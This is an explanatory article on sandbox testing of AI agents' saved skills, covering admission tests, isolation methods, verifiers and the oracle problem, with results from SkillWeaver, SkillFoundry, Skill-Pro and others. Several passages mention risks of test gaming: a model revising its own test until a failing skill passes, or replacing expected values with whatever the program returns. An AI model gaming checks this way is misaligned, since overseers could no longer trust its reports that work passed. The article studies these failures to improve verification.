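# Testing an AI agent's learned skills in a sandbox before reuse

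## What is an agent's procedural memory, and what does testing it before reuse mean?

An AI agent is a large language model connected to tools that let it carry out a task in steps, such as opening files, running programs, filling in web forms, and reading the results. By default, it starts each task with little more than its training and instructions. An agent that worked out how to export a report from an accounting system on Monday would have to work it out again on Tuesday. Many agents therefore keep a record of what worked. The part that covers how to do things is the agent's procedural memory. Each reusable procedure in it is a skill, and the agent picks skills from a collection called a skill library.

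Testing a skill before reuse means running it somewhere it can do no damage and letting the agent rely on it only if the outcome is good enough. Programmers have long tested ordinary software this way. Skills differ because the agent often writes them itself, part of a skill may be English prose that a model interprets again on every run, and a new skill can go into use without any person having read it.

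### Knowing how to act

The term "procedural memory" comes from cognitive psychology, which distinguishes knowing facts from knowing how to do things. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sort an agent's long-term memory into three kinds in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*. Episodic memory holds events, such as a plan that failed last week because an access key was missing. Semantic memory holds facts, such as a client's address or the definition of a term. Procedural memory holds routines, such as the sequence search, read, extract, cite.

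In practice, these kinds of memory are often poorly separated. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that carry stored state from one task to the next, points out that older cognitive architectures such as Soar were built to keep them apart. In a language-model agent, all three are often text entries in one store, distinguished only by a tag. The retrieval system may then treat a passing remark and a procedure that deletes files the same way when it supplies them to the model.

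A skill also differs from a tool, such as a web search or a command that writes a file. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) notes that a tool makes an action available but leaves open when and how to use it. A skill supplies that procedure, often by calling several tools in order. The same Python function can be either, according to *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers on skill libraries that change over time. It is a tool if somebody simply hands it to the agent, and a skill if the agent proposes it, revises it from experience and maintains it.

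### Code, written workflows and packages

Some skills are executable code. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays the video game Minecraft, saved programs that had worked and reused them in later tasks. Code is well suited to testing because a tester can run it on a known input and compare the output with the expected one.

Other skills are written workflows that a model reads and follows. *Memp* (Fang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of storing them: the full step-by-step record of an earlier successful run, and a shorter abstract script distilled from such records. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in 42% of test tasks with no procedural memory, 56% with scripts, 74% with full records and 78% with both. The average number of steps fell from about 24 to 15. Results were more mixed on TravelPlanner, a trip-planning benchmark, where GPT-4o's score for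 meeting hard constraints dropped from 12.9 without memory to 9.8 with both forms and 5.5 with scripts alone. GPT-4o is an older model, but the drop shows that a procedure can make later runs worse even when it comes from a run the researchers selected as correct.

The third common form is a package, a folder that contains plain-language instructions in a file named SKILL.md and, optionally, scripts and reference material. According to Li, the agent first sees only a short description, loads the full instructions if the description seems to fit the task, and opens the scripts when it needs them. A package can therefore fail in several places. A script may pass all its own tests while the instructions lead the model to run it on the wrong folder, or the description may be so broad that the agent loads the package for tasks it was never meant for.

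Some systems instead train a skill into the model's weights, where a tester can probe it only through the model's behaviour.

### The parts of a skill

Suppose a small firm asks its agent to clear old invoices out of a shared folder. The agent writes a short program that reads the date on each invoice and moves every invoice dated before 1 April 2026 into an archive. The firm's invoices use the American date format, so the program reads the month first. The program works, and the agent proposes to save it as a skill.

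*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill as a combination of four parts, S = (C, π, T, R). The table shows the paper's description of each part next to the matching part of the invoice skill.

| Part | What it settles | In the invoice skill | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability condition, C | Whether the skill suits the present situation and goal | There is a folder of invoices and a request to archive the old ones | The skill offers no basis for selecting it |
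| Policy, π | What to do next, given the current observation and the history so far | Read the date, compare it with 1 April 2026, move the file or leave it | Only a description remains, with nothing to run |
| Termination condition, T | When the skill has finished | No unread invoice remains in the folder | A caller does not know when to resume its own work |
| Interface, R | The name, the inputs and what comes back | A name, a folder path, a count of files moved | Other programs and skills have no way to call it |

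C takes an observation and a goal and returns 1 or 0. The policy returns either a basic action or the name of another skill, so one skill can contain others. This scheme extends the older idea of an "option" in reinforcement learning, which consists of a set of starting states, a policy and a stopping rule. *Skill-Pro* (2026) keeps those three parts but writes them in ordinary language, stating when to activate, how to act and when to hand back control.

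None of the four parts defines a correct result. The termination condition marks the end of the work, but Jiang and colleagues define it to cover both failed and successful endings, so anyone testing the skill needs a standard of success from elsewhere. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) partly fills this gap with a six-part definition that includes the skill's intended effects on its environment.

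Now suppose a European supplier's invoice arrives with the date 03/04/2026, meaning 3 April. The program reads the date as 4 March, classifies the invoice as old, and archives it. The folder empties as expected, the termination condition holds, and the program returns the count through the interface without an error message. Either changing the policy to handle both date orders or changing the applicability condition to restrict the skill to American files would fix the problem. A test that used only American invoices would not have revealed it.

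### The admission test and its surroundings

Saving a skill changes what the agent will do later, so Li separates proposing a skill from letting it into the library. Write Lₜ for the library at time t and S* for a candidate skill. In the simplest case, where the only change under consideration is the addition of one skill, the rule is:

Lₜ₊₁ = Lₜ ∪ {S*} if the admission test accepts S*, and Lₜ₊₁ = Lₜ otherwise.

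The admission test determines whether a candidate skill enters the library. An edited skill counts as a new candidate, as does a skill made by merging two others. If a candidate fails, the system keeps the earlier version or sets the candidate aside for review. A system that accepts every candidate technically has an admission test, but its library only grows.

The sandbox is an isolated environment where the skill can run without touching real files, accounts or services. For the invoice skill, a copy of the folder and a dummy archive would be enough. The verifier is the program, model or person that decides whether a run succeeded. Here it might be a short program that compares the files in the dummy archive with a list prepared beforehand. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, loads skills and carries out its actions. The same written skill can behave differently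 under another harness because that harness may offer different tools or load the instructions at a different moment.

Context is everything outside the skill that can change its effect: the inputs, the environment, the model, the harness, the other skills in the library and any stored state. (Engineers also use the word more narrowly, for the text a model is given.) An admission test samples some contexts, and an acceptance is evidence about those and others that resemble them in the respects that matter. For the invoice skill, the date order on the invoices is the part of the context that matters, and nobody thought to vary it in the test.

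### Why reuse raises the stakes

An agent that improvises each time might misread a European date on one run and get it right on the next, but saved code repeats the mistake every time the same input comes up. Given European invoices for every date in 2026, the skill would wrongly archive those from 27 dates, the first three days of each month from April to December. It would also fail to archive old invoices from another 27 dates, the 4th to the 12th of January, February and March. On 90 dates it would do the right thing whether or not it misread the date. The remaining 221 dates fall after the 12th of a month, and there a strict program would stop with an error, since no month has a number above 12. Most of the failures would therefore be visible, but on the 54 dates with wrong archiving decisions, the skill would report a normal run.

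A written workflow is less rigid because the model may notice that an invoice comes from Germany and adjust, though it may also follow the instruction as written.

Ding and colleagues distinguish kinds of memory by their consequences, because the model can weigh a recalled fact against other evidence but can execute a recalled skill. Errors can also spread when one skill calls another. For example, a skill that adds up the open invoices for a tax return would inherit the errors of the skill that archived them.

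Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, add that a saved procedure is separated from the evidence that justified it. A workflow may have succeeded by luck or because of a shortcut specific to one benchmark. Once the agent has saved it as a general skill, it can no longer see the circumstances of that success, and it repeats the weakness wherever the skill seems to apply. Han, Yu and colleagues recommend treating a write to memory as a high-impact operation, with safeguards that include periodic review and a way to withdraw a skill.

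Repetition can also benefit the user. Jiang and colleagues compare a skill that someone has verified in several contexts to a tested library function, which programmers rightly trust more than code written on the spot. They cite SkillsBench, a benchmark on which human-curated skills raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while agent-written skills lowered them by 1.3 points. The two groups of skills differ both in who wrote them and in how carefully they were checked, so the comparison does not measure the effect of testing alone, but it is a reason not to assume that a saved skill will help.

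### Three moments for a test

A test can take place before the agent saves a skill, at the moment of reuse, or during maintenance of the library.

A tester who checks a skill before saving it can use the task that produced it and any other cases someone thinks to add. Rejecting the skill at this point does little harm, because nothing depends on it yet. However, the tester doesn't know what inputs the skill will receive later. For example, the tester has the American folder but not the European invoice, which hasn't arrived yet.

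When the agent is about to reuse the invoice skill, it has the actual input, so it could run the skill on a copy of the new folder and check which files the skill would move. This would catch the misread date only if the verifier could learn the date order independently, for instance from the supplier's country. A verifier that also read dates month first would approve the mistake. The test also delays every call it precedes.

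Maintenance tests happen between tasks, either on a schedule or after something has changed, such as the model, a tool or a file format. They can use records of how the skill performed in earlier tasks. Li's survey covers some systems that apply the gate around the time a skill is written and others that apply it again as the library ages. One system, PSN, accepts certain edits provisionally and reverses them if performance on recent tasks falls.

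Ding and colleagues found that almost no system checks a stored procedure again at the middle moment, when the agent is about to reuse it. The few exceptions they name are Memp, which retires outdated procedures; work that checks whether skills still produce their intended outcomes as the environment changes; and work that tries to prove a skill stays within its declared permissions. Memp may not be a real exception, because Fang and colleagues describe it as adding, correcting and removing procedures in response to feedback from completed runs, which is closer to maintenance than to a check before the next call.

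The strength of the finding depends on how Ding and colleagues assembled their literature. They began with 97 works, mostly surveys of agent memory and closely related work, and added 338 more in fifteen rounds of searching, for a total of 435. Nearly all date from 2023 to 2026. They labelled each work by the operations on stored state that it addresses. Of the 435 works, 269 address retrieval, 200 address writing and 87 address validation. Most of those 87 treat validation only implicitly, as a filter on what the agent retrieves. A second coder labelled a sample of 236 works blind, and the pooled agreement between the two coders was 0.82.

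Ding and colleagues call the corpus a scoped map and warn against reading it as a census. Many of their search rounds deliberately looked for work on permissions, deletion, rollback and other controls, so the scarcity of checks is unlikely to result from a search biased toward retrieval. But none of those rounds targeted the retesting of skills by name, and the 87 works cover all kinds of stored state, not just skills. The statement about reuse is their interpretation of the literature on procedural skills, and they give no separate count for it. It also describes only published research, and a company that retests its agents' skills before each call would have no particular reason to publish a paper about it.

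## How does an agent test a skill in a sandbox before saving it?

Running a new skill once and looking at the output is a weak test. A more careful tester also writes down the expected result beforehand and records what the run changed. Most of this is ordinary software testing, except that in many of the systems below, a language model writes the skill, picks the test inputs and judges the outcome. A single misunderstanding can therefore affect the whole test.

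### One test, step by step

Suppose the agent has proposed the invoice skill, with its cut-off date of 1 April 2026. The tester takes an empty sandbox and adds only the dependencies the skill declares: a version of Python, a library that reads PDF files, and permission to write to two folders. If the program also relies on a second library or a saved password on the agent's own machine, it will fail in the sandbox, which shows that the declaration was incomplete.

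Next, the tester loads some test data. Five files are enough to show the idea.

| File | Date on the invoice | Where it should end up |
|---|---|---|
| A17.pdf | 02/17/2026 | Archive |
| A18.pdf | 03/31/2026 | Archive |
| A19.pdf | 04/01/2026 | Original folder, because 1 April is not before 1 April |
| A20.pdf | 05/20/2026 | Original folder |
| notes.txt | None | Original folder |

The tester also puts a different, older document named A17.pdf in the archive to see how the skill handles a duplicate name. Whoever fills in the last column must do so without consulting the skill, or the expected results would contain the skill's mistakes.

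Before the run, the tester records the starting state, for example by listing every file in both folders with its fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if the contents change. The harness then calls the skill with a time limit and no network access. It logs the output, any error messages and any attempt to reach something outside the sandbox.

The skill should return the number 2, but the tester also has to check its side effects. The archive should now hold the two old invoices with their fingerprints unchanged, the other three files should be where they were, and the older A17.pdf should still exist. On Linux, Python's basic rename command replaces an existing file of the same name without a warning. A skill built on that command would overwrite the older A17.pdf but still return 2 and leave the folder looking right. The tester would detect the loss by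 comparing fingerprints.

After the run, the tester restores the starting state. Without this reset, a second run would not repeat the first test, because it would find no old invoices and the correct answer would be 0. Repeated runs from the same state can show that a result depends on something the tester did not control, such as the clock or the order in which the system lists files. Calling the skill twice without a reset is still worth doing as a separate test, to see whether the second call does any damage.

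Finally, the tester saves the test data, the log, the differences between the two states and the verdict, along with the versions of the skill, its libraries, the model and the harness. A fingerprint of the skill's own files identifies the version the verdict applies to. If the agent later changes a line in those files, the fingerprint no longer matches.

Once someone has fixed the name collision, the skill will pass this test, because none of the five files has a European date.

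### Kinds of isolation

A sandbox has to resemble the real setting closely enough for test results to apply there. The common kinds of isolation differ in which parts of that setting they reproduce.

| Kind | What it reproduces | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | The actual machine and its installed software, with limits on files, network, memory and time | A clean starting state, and strong protection if the operating system has a flaw |
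| Container | A chosen set of files, libraries and settings, the same at every start | A separate operating-system kernel, since a container normally shares the host's, and often desktop programs and special hardware |
| Virtual machine | A whole computer with its own operating system, which a tester can save and restore | The user's real accounts and outside services, and some speed |
| Mocked service | The form of a service's replies, such as a bank's confirmation message | Real data, delays and errors, except those that somebody wrote into the mock |
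| Simulator | The rules of a world, such as a game or a robot's surroundings | Whatever its builders simplified |
| Copy of a website | The pages, forms and database of a site | Later changes to the live site, other users, and outside parties such as payment providers |

Testers often combine containers and mocks, for example by running a skill in a container to confine it and connecting it to a mocked bank that stands in for the real one. A container with a dummy folder would suit the invoice skill if the firm keeps its files on a Linux server. If the staff use Windows, the test result for the name collision would be wrong, because Python's rename command overwrites an existing file on Linux but stops with an error on Windows. Other skills need a licensed program or a physical device that no container can supply.

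Website copies matter because much of the research on agent skills concerns agents that use a browser. The usual test bed is WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on self-hosted websites that imitate a shop, a forum, a software-development site, a content-management system and a map service. *SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) used both WebArena and live sites. On the copied shop, the agent wrote and tried out a function that goes through the whole checkout, and the function's usage log shows a completed order with an order number. On a real shop, the same trial would have resulted in a real purchase. When the agent explored live sites, the researchers instructed it to avoid actions with side effects, such as creating accounts or contacting people. During the live evaluation, they also checked by hand that every action was safe before it ran. An agent on a live site therefore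 works in a realistic environment but can try out fewer skills.

### Running new code until it works

The approach goes back to two systems from 2023. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 write a program for a task in Minecraft, ran it in the game, and returned the error messages and the game's responses to the model for another attempt, for up to four rounds. A second instance of GPT-4 acted as a critic, and the program entered the skill library only if the critic decided from the agent's state that the task was complete. Without the critic, the agent discovered 73% fewer distinct items, but the critic also determined when the agent moved on to a new task, so the drop reflects more than the loss of skill checking. The critic sometimes made mistakes, such as failing to recognise spider string as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider. *LLMs as Tool Makers* (Cai and colleagues,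 2023) used something closer to a conventional unit test. A strong model wrote a Python function from a few solved examples and tested it on a few others with known answers, and a cheaper model then used the finished function.

SkillWeaver applies the same loop to websites, with Python functions that operate a browser as its skills. It works in three stages:

1. In the proposal stage, GPT-4o looks at a page and suggests skills that the library lacks. It rates each suggestion by its usefulness and the number of clicks and keystrokes involved, and picks the one with the highest total.
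2. In the synthesis stage, the agent practises the task. A model judges from the log of actions and the final screenshot whether the attempt succeeded. If it did, the model turns the successful run into a function, and a program scans the code for common mistakes.
3. In the honing stage, the agent tests and repairs the function. If the function needs no inputs, the agent simply runs it. Otherwise, the model invents inputs that serve as test cases.

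Honing catches faults in the agent's code. For example, one function was meant to delete merged branches, which are finished lines of work, from a project on the software-development site. The browser tool raised an error because the function referred only to "the text box" on a page that had two. The agent changed the function to specify the text box inside the confirmation window.

Zheng and colleagues marked a function as verified once it ran without raising an exception, the error signal that stops a Python program. They found that faulty functions could pass by suppressing every possible error. In their example, a function that should change a product's stock level checks whether each button exists before clicking it. If the button is missing, the function prints a message and stops. On the wrong page, it would change nothing and still pass. The invoice skill would also pass, since it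 misfiles some European invoices without raising an exception.

The test can also fail to confirm a skill that may work. The agent wrote a function that adds a collaborator to a project, but it could not confirm that the function worked because it had no list of email addresses to use as realistic inputs.

SkillWeaver ran 160 iterations on each website, each either attempting a new skill or testing an existing one. The resulting skills raised average success rates on WebArena from 22.6% to 29.8% for GPT-4o and from 9.2% to 14.1% for GPT-4o-mini. On 57 tasks from four live websites, the rate rose from 40.2% to 56.2%, or about nine more tasks. These figures measure the whole system, and Zheng and colleagues report no version without the honing stage, so the figures don't show how much the testing contributed.

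### Running the original task again

A function can run without errors and still not help with the task it came from. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*, test for this by having the agent redo the whole task with the new skill. Their system, Agent Skill Induction, starts after an agent has finished a web task and a model has judged the attempt correct. The model then writes one or more functions that each combine several of the agent's steps.

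In the paper's example, the agent opens the reviews section of a shop's administration site, searches for the word "satisfied", and reports the answer, 2. The model writes one function that opens the reviews and another that searches them. It then rewrites the original sequence of steps to call these functions wherever possible, because the researchers found that agents often ignored new functions when simply given the same task again. The system executes the rewritten sequence first and then lets the agent finish the task.

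Before execution, the system removes every ordinary step that comes after the last call to a new function. In the example, the original run ends by sending the message "2". If that step stayed in, the rerun would give the right answer even if both new functions were broken. Without that step, the agent has to find the number on the page that the functions produced.

The rerun passes if it meets three conditions:

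- A model judges that the run solved the task.
- The run calls at least one new function.
- Every call to a skill changes something in the environment.

Only the functions that the run called enter the library. The third condition catches functions that silently do nothing, the fault that SkillWeaver's check missed. This condition would be too strict for some other skills, such as the invoice skill, which should change nothing in a folder that has no old invoices.

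New programs passed this test on 15.6% of turns. The comparison system, Agent Workflow Memory, saves written workflows without running them, and it added skills 31.4% of the time. On WebArena, an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 32.7% of tasks without skills, 36.3% with the written workflows and 40.4% with Agent Skill Induction. The paper reports the gains from Agent Skill Induction as 23.5% and 11.3%, but these are relative gains, equal to 7.7 and 4.1 percentage points. The same model acted as agent, skill writer and judge during learning. The judge's errors could affect which skills entered the library but not the final scores, which came from WebArena's own programs.

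Wang, Gandhi and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of verification, using only the shopping site. The agent solved 32.6% of tasks when it could read unverified written skills, and 39.0% when it could read verified programs rewritten as text. This is the fairest comparison, because the agent reads text in both cases. The agent solved 36.4% when it could read the original verified programs but not call them, and 40.1% when it could call them.

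Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking, because the model also wrote the two sets of skills differently. The verified texts began as programs, which the researchers found to be less redundant and more general than the other system's workflows. The 32.6% baseline is also uncertain. In the paper's main results, that is the shopping score of the agent with no skills, while the agent with written workflows scores 34.8%. With 34.8% as the baseline, the result still favours checking, but the gap shrinks from 6.4 points to 4.2, or about eight of WebArena's 187 shopping tasks.

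Rerunning the original task is also limited because it tests the skill only on the one case where the agent has already succeeded. For the invoice skill, this would mean repeating the work on the American folder. The web skills had a similar problem when the researchers moved them from the copied sites to live ones. One sorting function chose an option from a drop-down menu on the copied shop, but it did not work on Target's website, where sorting opens a sidebar. The agents usually noticed this and rarely called the function. Across ten queries per site, the learned skills still raised success from 80% to 90% on Target, from 40% to 76.7% on Reddit and from 63.3% to 93.3% on Google Maps.

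### Testing a skill against its contract

Both web systems learn a skill from a run that has just succeeded, so they have at least one working case, while a skill that a model compiles from documentation has none. *SkillFoundry* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) builds scientific skills from software repositories, manuals, notebooks and papers. A model first extracts a skill contract, which states what the skill needs, does and should produce. It then builds a package with instructions and, where possible, scripts and tests.

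SkillFoundry checks the package in several ways. An execution test runs the skill's test command to check that the skill works as its contract describes. A system test is for skills that need particular infrastructure, such as software that schedules jobs on a computing cluster. A synthetic-data test uses invented inputs, which helps when the real data source is expensive or unstable, or limits the number of requests. This test checks whether the skill accepts all the files and settings named in its contract and whether the same input gives the same output each time. The five invoices in the table above would serve as a synthetic-data test.

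If a skill fails, a model diagnoses the fault, revises the skill or its test, and runs the test again. This continues until the skill passes or the system drops it. The library held 286 skills at the time of the paper, and all of them had passed the required tests. Because the system repairs or removes every failure, this pass rate is guaranteed and gives little evidence of how demanding the tests were. Letting the model revise the test also creates a risk that it could get a failing skill to pass by weakening the test.

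A skill can run without errors and still not help, so SkillFoundry also has an agent attempt suitable tasks with and without the skill. If the skill offers no clear advantage, a model revises it and repeats the comparison. Shen and colleagues describe internal validation as a screening step and rely on other evidence of usefulness.

The same coding agent improved on five of the six datasets in MoSciBench, a benchmark of scientific data analysis, when it had the skills. Average accuracy rose from 61.2% to 66.7% under the scoring rule in the benchmark's code and from 43.9% to 53.1% under the rule in its paper. The percentages are consistent with datasets of only 13 to 17 questions each. If so, some of the gains amount to one more correct answer. The agent's code ran successfully in 100% of cases both with and without the skills, so a test that checked only whether the code ran would have found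 no difference. Like the SkillWeaver paper, this one doesn't report results for a version of the system without the tests.

### Scoring a candidate on old runs

In *Skill-Pro*, skills are written instructions that a model revises after reviewing a batch of recorded past runs. Before saving a revision, the system uses those same recordings, rather than a new run, to estimate whether the change would have been an improvement.

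For each recorded action, the system compares how likely the model is to choose that action with the revised skill and with the old one. Write ρ for the first probability divided by the second. The system also calculates an advantage, A, which is the reward the agent went on to collect from that point minus a running average. A is positive if things went better than usual after the action. The score J of a revised skill is the average over all recorded steps of

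min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A).

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so a revision gets no extra credit for departing far from the old behaviour. This formula comes from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning technique. The system scores several revisions and keeps the best one if its score is above zero.

For example, suppose a recording has two steps and ε is 0.2. The first action had an advantage of 0.5, and the revised skill makes it 1.5 times as likely. Clipping lowers this ratio from 1.5 to 1.2, so the step contributes 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. The second action had an advantage of −0.3, and the revised skill makes it half as likely. Clipping raises this ratio from 0.5 to 0.8, so the step contributes 0.8 × −0.3 = −0.24. The average of the two contributions is 0.18, so the revision passes.

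A positive score does not guarantee that the revised skill will outperform the old one, although according to the paper it should. An exact copy of the old skill would have a ratio of 1 at both steps and would score (0.5 − 0.3)/2 = 0.1. Passing the threshold therefore depends partly on whether the recorded batch went better than the running average. Comparing each revision's score with the old skill's score would be a stricter test.

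This check is safe because nothing runs, and it saves the time of new runs. It requires a model whose action probabilities the tester can read, and it cannot show what happens after an action that nobody has tried. For example, if a revised invoice workflow added a first step of looking up the supplier's country, recordings without that step could not show whether it helped.

The researchers tested the check directly by removing it and letting every revision into the library. In Mastermind, a code-breaking game, the average return fell from 0.606 to 0.453, and the share of stored skills that the agent ever used fell from 0.925 to 0.222. The returns varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.234 and 0.167. In another version, the researchers kept the check but had the system remove the oldest skills instead of those with the worst results in use. The return then fell to 0.439. In this game,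 tracking skills after saving them seems to have mattered about as much as checking them beforehand.

### Written skills need an agent to run them

A tester can call the invoice program directly, but a written skill such as "move invoices dated before 1 April 2026 to the archive" does nothing until a model reads it. Testing a written skill therefore always means testing a particular agent following it. *Skill-Pro* represents the agent's choice of action as a ~ π(a | s, ω), where the probability of each action a depends on the current state s and the skill's text ω. If the tester replaces the model, these probabilities change even though ω stays the same.

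*Skill-Pro*'s results with other models show the size of this effect. The paper used the small model Gemma-2-9B to learn a set of Mastermind skills, then gave the set to three other models. Compared with the same models without any memory, the average return rose from 0.497 to 0.615 for Qwen3-32B, but only from 0.414 to 0.444 for Gemma-3-4B and from 0.613 to 0.647 for Llama-3.3-70B. The standard deviations are again larger than the gains, so the ranking of the three models is uncertain.

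Results also vary when the model stays the same. Shen and colleagues gave Biomni, a biomedical agent, a skill for a genetics workflow that identifies cells relevant to a disease, and ran it three times on the same data. Experts scored the completeness of each analysis out of 7 without knowing whether the agent had the skill. The runs with the skill scored 6, 7 and 3, and the runs without it scored 3, 4 and 4. A tester who saw only one run with the skill might have rejected the skill or thought it flawless, depending on the run.

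A successful run doesn't show that the skill caused the success. One of the three runs without the skill also matched the experts' numerical results exactly. This is why SkillFoundry's comparison of runs with and without the skill is informative, and why Agent Skill Induction requires the rerun to call a new function. The basic form of such a comparison is a paired run, in which the agent attempts the same task from the same starting state with and without the skill.

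Code skills have a similar problem once an agent decides when to call them. In one of SkillWeaver's failed tasks, the agent had to save a hamburger recipe but never called the search function it had learned for that site. In another, it needed a recipe for cookies without nuts and chose the right function, but its search term, "chocolate chip, -nuts", returned nothing. Testing either function directly with sensible inputs would not have revealed these failures.

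The model that tests a skill may also differ from the one that later uses it. SkillFoundry used GPT-5.4-mini to test skills and compare results with and without them, but the agent that used the skills on MoSciBench ran on GPT-5.1-Codex-mini. The benchmark gains suggest that many of the skills still worked with the second model. However, even if a written skill passes with one model, another may follow the same text differently.

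## Who or what decides that a skill has passed?

Running the invoice skill in a sandbox shows which files it moves, but someone or something still has to decide whether those were the right files. Software testers call the source of that decision a test oracle, and the difficulty of finding a reliable one the oracle problem.

*Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 178 publications, divides a test into a prefix, which sets up the situation and calls the code, and an oracle, which checks the result. For a function that returns the larger of two numbers, the prefix might supply 3 and 7, and the oracle would check that the result is 7. For the invoice skill, the prefix is easy to prepare at any size, since a tester can copy a folder of 4,000 invoices in seconds. The oracle is harder because someone has to work out where each invoice belongs.

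An oracle used in an admission test can let a bad skill into the library or keep a good one out. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return a sorted version of a list without changing the original. A test that checks only the returned list would accept a function that also rearranges the original. A test that expects two equal items in a particular order would reject a correct function if nobody had asked for that order.

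### Five kinds of verifier

| Verifier | What it compares the run with | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | Rules that somebody wrote beforehand | Anything outside the rules, such as an overwritten file when the rules cover only the count |
| Test written by the agent | The agent's own expectation | Errors in the agent's understanding of the task |
| Language model as judge | A list of criteria and the model's general knowledge | Effects that do not appear in the log or screenshot, and plausible mistakes |
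| Agreement between several solutions | The most common result | Mistakes that most of the solutions share |
| Human reviewer | The reviewer's knowledge of the task | Cases the reviewer does not think of or has no time to check |

Fixed programs give the same verdict every time, but their rules are often crude. The verifier in *SkillCraft* (2026) rejects a skill if more than half of its output fields contain "Unknown", "None" or 0. This catches skills that run without errors but find nothing. It would also reject the invoice skill for correctly returning 0 and accept any wrong count above 0.

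A language model can judge things that are hard to write as rules, but the result depends on what the model gets to see. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* describes systems in which a second model rates a candidate's description for clarity, modularity and overlap with existing skills. That model never sees a run, so it has no evidence about what the skill does. The system in *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026) first runs a candidate in three mock situations to catch crashes. A "teacher" model then scores it from 0 to 1 on five dimensions, which the system combines as

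Q = 0.25 × concept + 0.20 × trigger + 0.20 × intervention + 0.20 × executability + 0.15 × validation utility.

The system rejects any candidate with an executability score below 0.3. Otherwise it follows the teacher's stated decision, and if there is none, it accepts a candidate with Q of at least 0.60. A candidate with 0.3 for executability and 0.9 for everything else would have a Q of 0.78 and pass the threshold, even though the teacher scored it low on executability. All five scores are also judgments by the same model, so one misunderstanding could raise several of them at once.

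*VeriHarness* (2026) gives the judge more information by letting it open the files that an agent produced and run code on them. It divides the checking among a resolver, a challenger and an adjudication step. People wrote its eighteen verification skills, some of which explain how to read a spreadsheet or PDF as evidence. Such a judge could open the European invoice and see the supplier's address, but its tools and instructions can also have faults. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) points out that a separate verifier becomes part of what the system has to trust, and proposes "inconclusive" and "verifier error" as possible verdicts alongside "passed" and "failed".

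When nobody has the correct answer, agreement between solutions can replace it. ConVerTest, a system by Chu and colleagues, generates several programs and several tests for the same task and runs every test on every program. It groups the programs that pass the same tests, favours groups with many programs and many passed tests, and uses a program from the best group as the reference for filtering the tests. On two benchmarks, this step raised the share of valid tests by 7 to 39 percentage points. The method works when the programs make different mistakes. If one model writes five versions of the invoice skill and all five read the month first in dates, they will agree on the wrong files.

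Human reviewers know things that aren't in any file, such as which suppliers are German. But an American reviewer may see nothing odd in a program that reads the month first in a date. Reviewers are also slow. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, notes that if a person has to read every line, agents can deliver code only as fast as people can review it.

### The same mistake in the code and the test

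Suppose the agent that wrote the invoice skill also writes a test for it, using the European invoice dated 03/04/2026. The agent again reads the month first, so it enters "archive" as the expected result. The program archives the file, and the test passes. More tests of this kind would not help, because on each of the 54 dates in 2026 where the skill makes a wrong archiving decision, the agent would enter that same decision as the expected result. If someone later corrected the program, the test would fail, and an agent that trusted the test might put the mistake back.

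This also happens when a model starts from the code. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) asked a model whether test assertions were correct, and its accuracy on correct assertions fell when the accompanying code had a bug. In one case, it rejected a correct assertion because the method "is expected to return -2", which was what the faulty code returned. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites a later experiment in which tests generated from faulty code detected about 14% of faults, compared with 25% otherwise.

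Automatic repair can make the problem worse. When a test fails, the fault may lie in the skill, the test or the sandbox. Liang and colleagues warn that replacing the expected value with whatever the program returned can hide the error the test found. Fixing a missing file in the test's setup doesn't carry this risk. A system that lets a model repair tests should therefore require separate evidence before it changes an expected result. A system that discards every test the current program fails should also require separate evidence first, since some of those tests may be right.

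### How good are the tests that agents write?

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from Python projects. In the five models that wrote enough tests to compare, the test files contained more statements that print a value than assertions that check one. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, averaged about 20 prints and 5 assertions on the tasks it solved and tested. A print can help an agent understand a program while it works, but a wrong printed value will not make the test fail if someone reruns the file later. More than half of the assertions compared a result with an exact expected value, which is useful only if that value is right.

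Chen and colleagues also changed the instructions to encourage or discourage new test files. GPT-5.2 went from writing them on 2.4% of tasks to nearly all, and solved 359 tasks both times, with 27 tasks newly solved and 27 no longer solved. Two models told to write no new tests solved 13 and 9 fewer tasks. None of these differences was statistically significant. The results show that the number of tests an agent writes is a poor measure of how well it has checked its work, but they do not show that the tests are useless, because each model attempted each task only once per set of instructions and the results do not rule out a real loss of up to about six percentage points.

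*VibeCheck* (Tabassum, Intesum and colleagues, 2026) examined the tests themselves. Three coding tools (Kiro, Antigravity and Cursor) and a plain language model, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote tests for 15 student software projects, and each reviewed the other three's tests. Depending on the tool that wrote them, the reviewers found weak assertions in 62.4% to 93.1% of test files and missing cases in 82.9% to 99.4%. One test was supposed to confirm that a program raises an error when an item is missing, but it checked the error's code only if an error occurred, so a program that raised no error would still pass.

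The percentages are uncertain. The reviewers also reported errors that would stop the tests from running in 36.0% to 75.5% of files, although the agents had run their tests while writing them. Some of these reports may be false alarms, and no person checked the scores. Because the reviewers shared one underlying model, their agreement is not independent confirmation. Their stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.21 with the quality score (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.44), so it would be a weak basis for admitting a skill.

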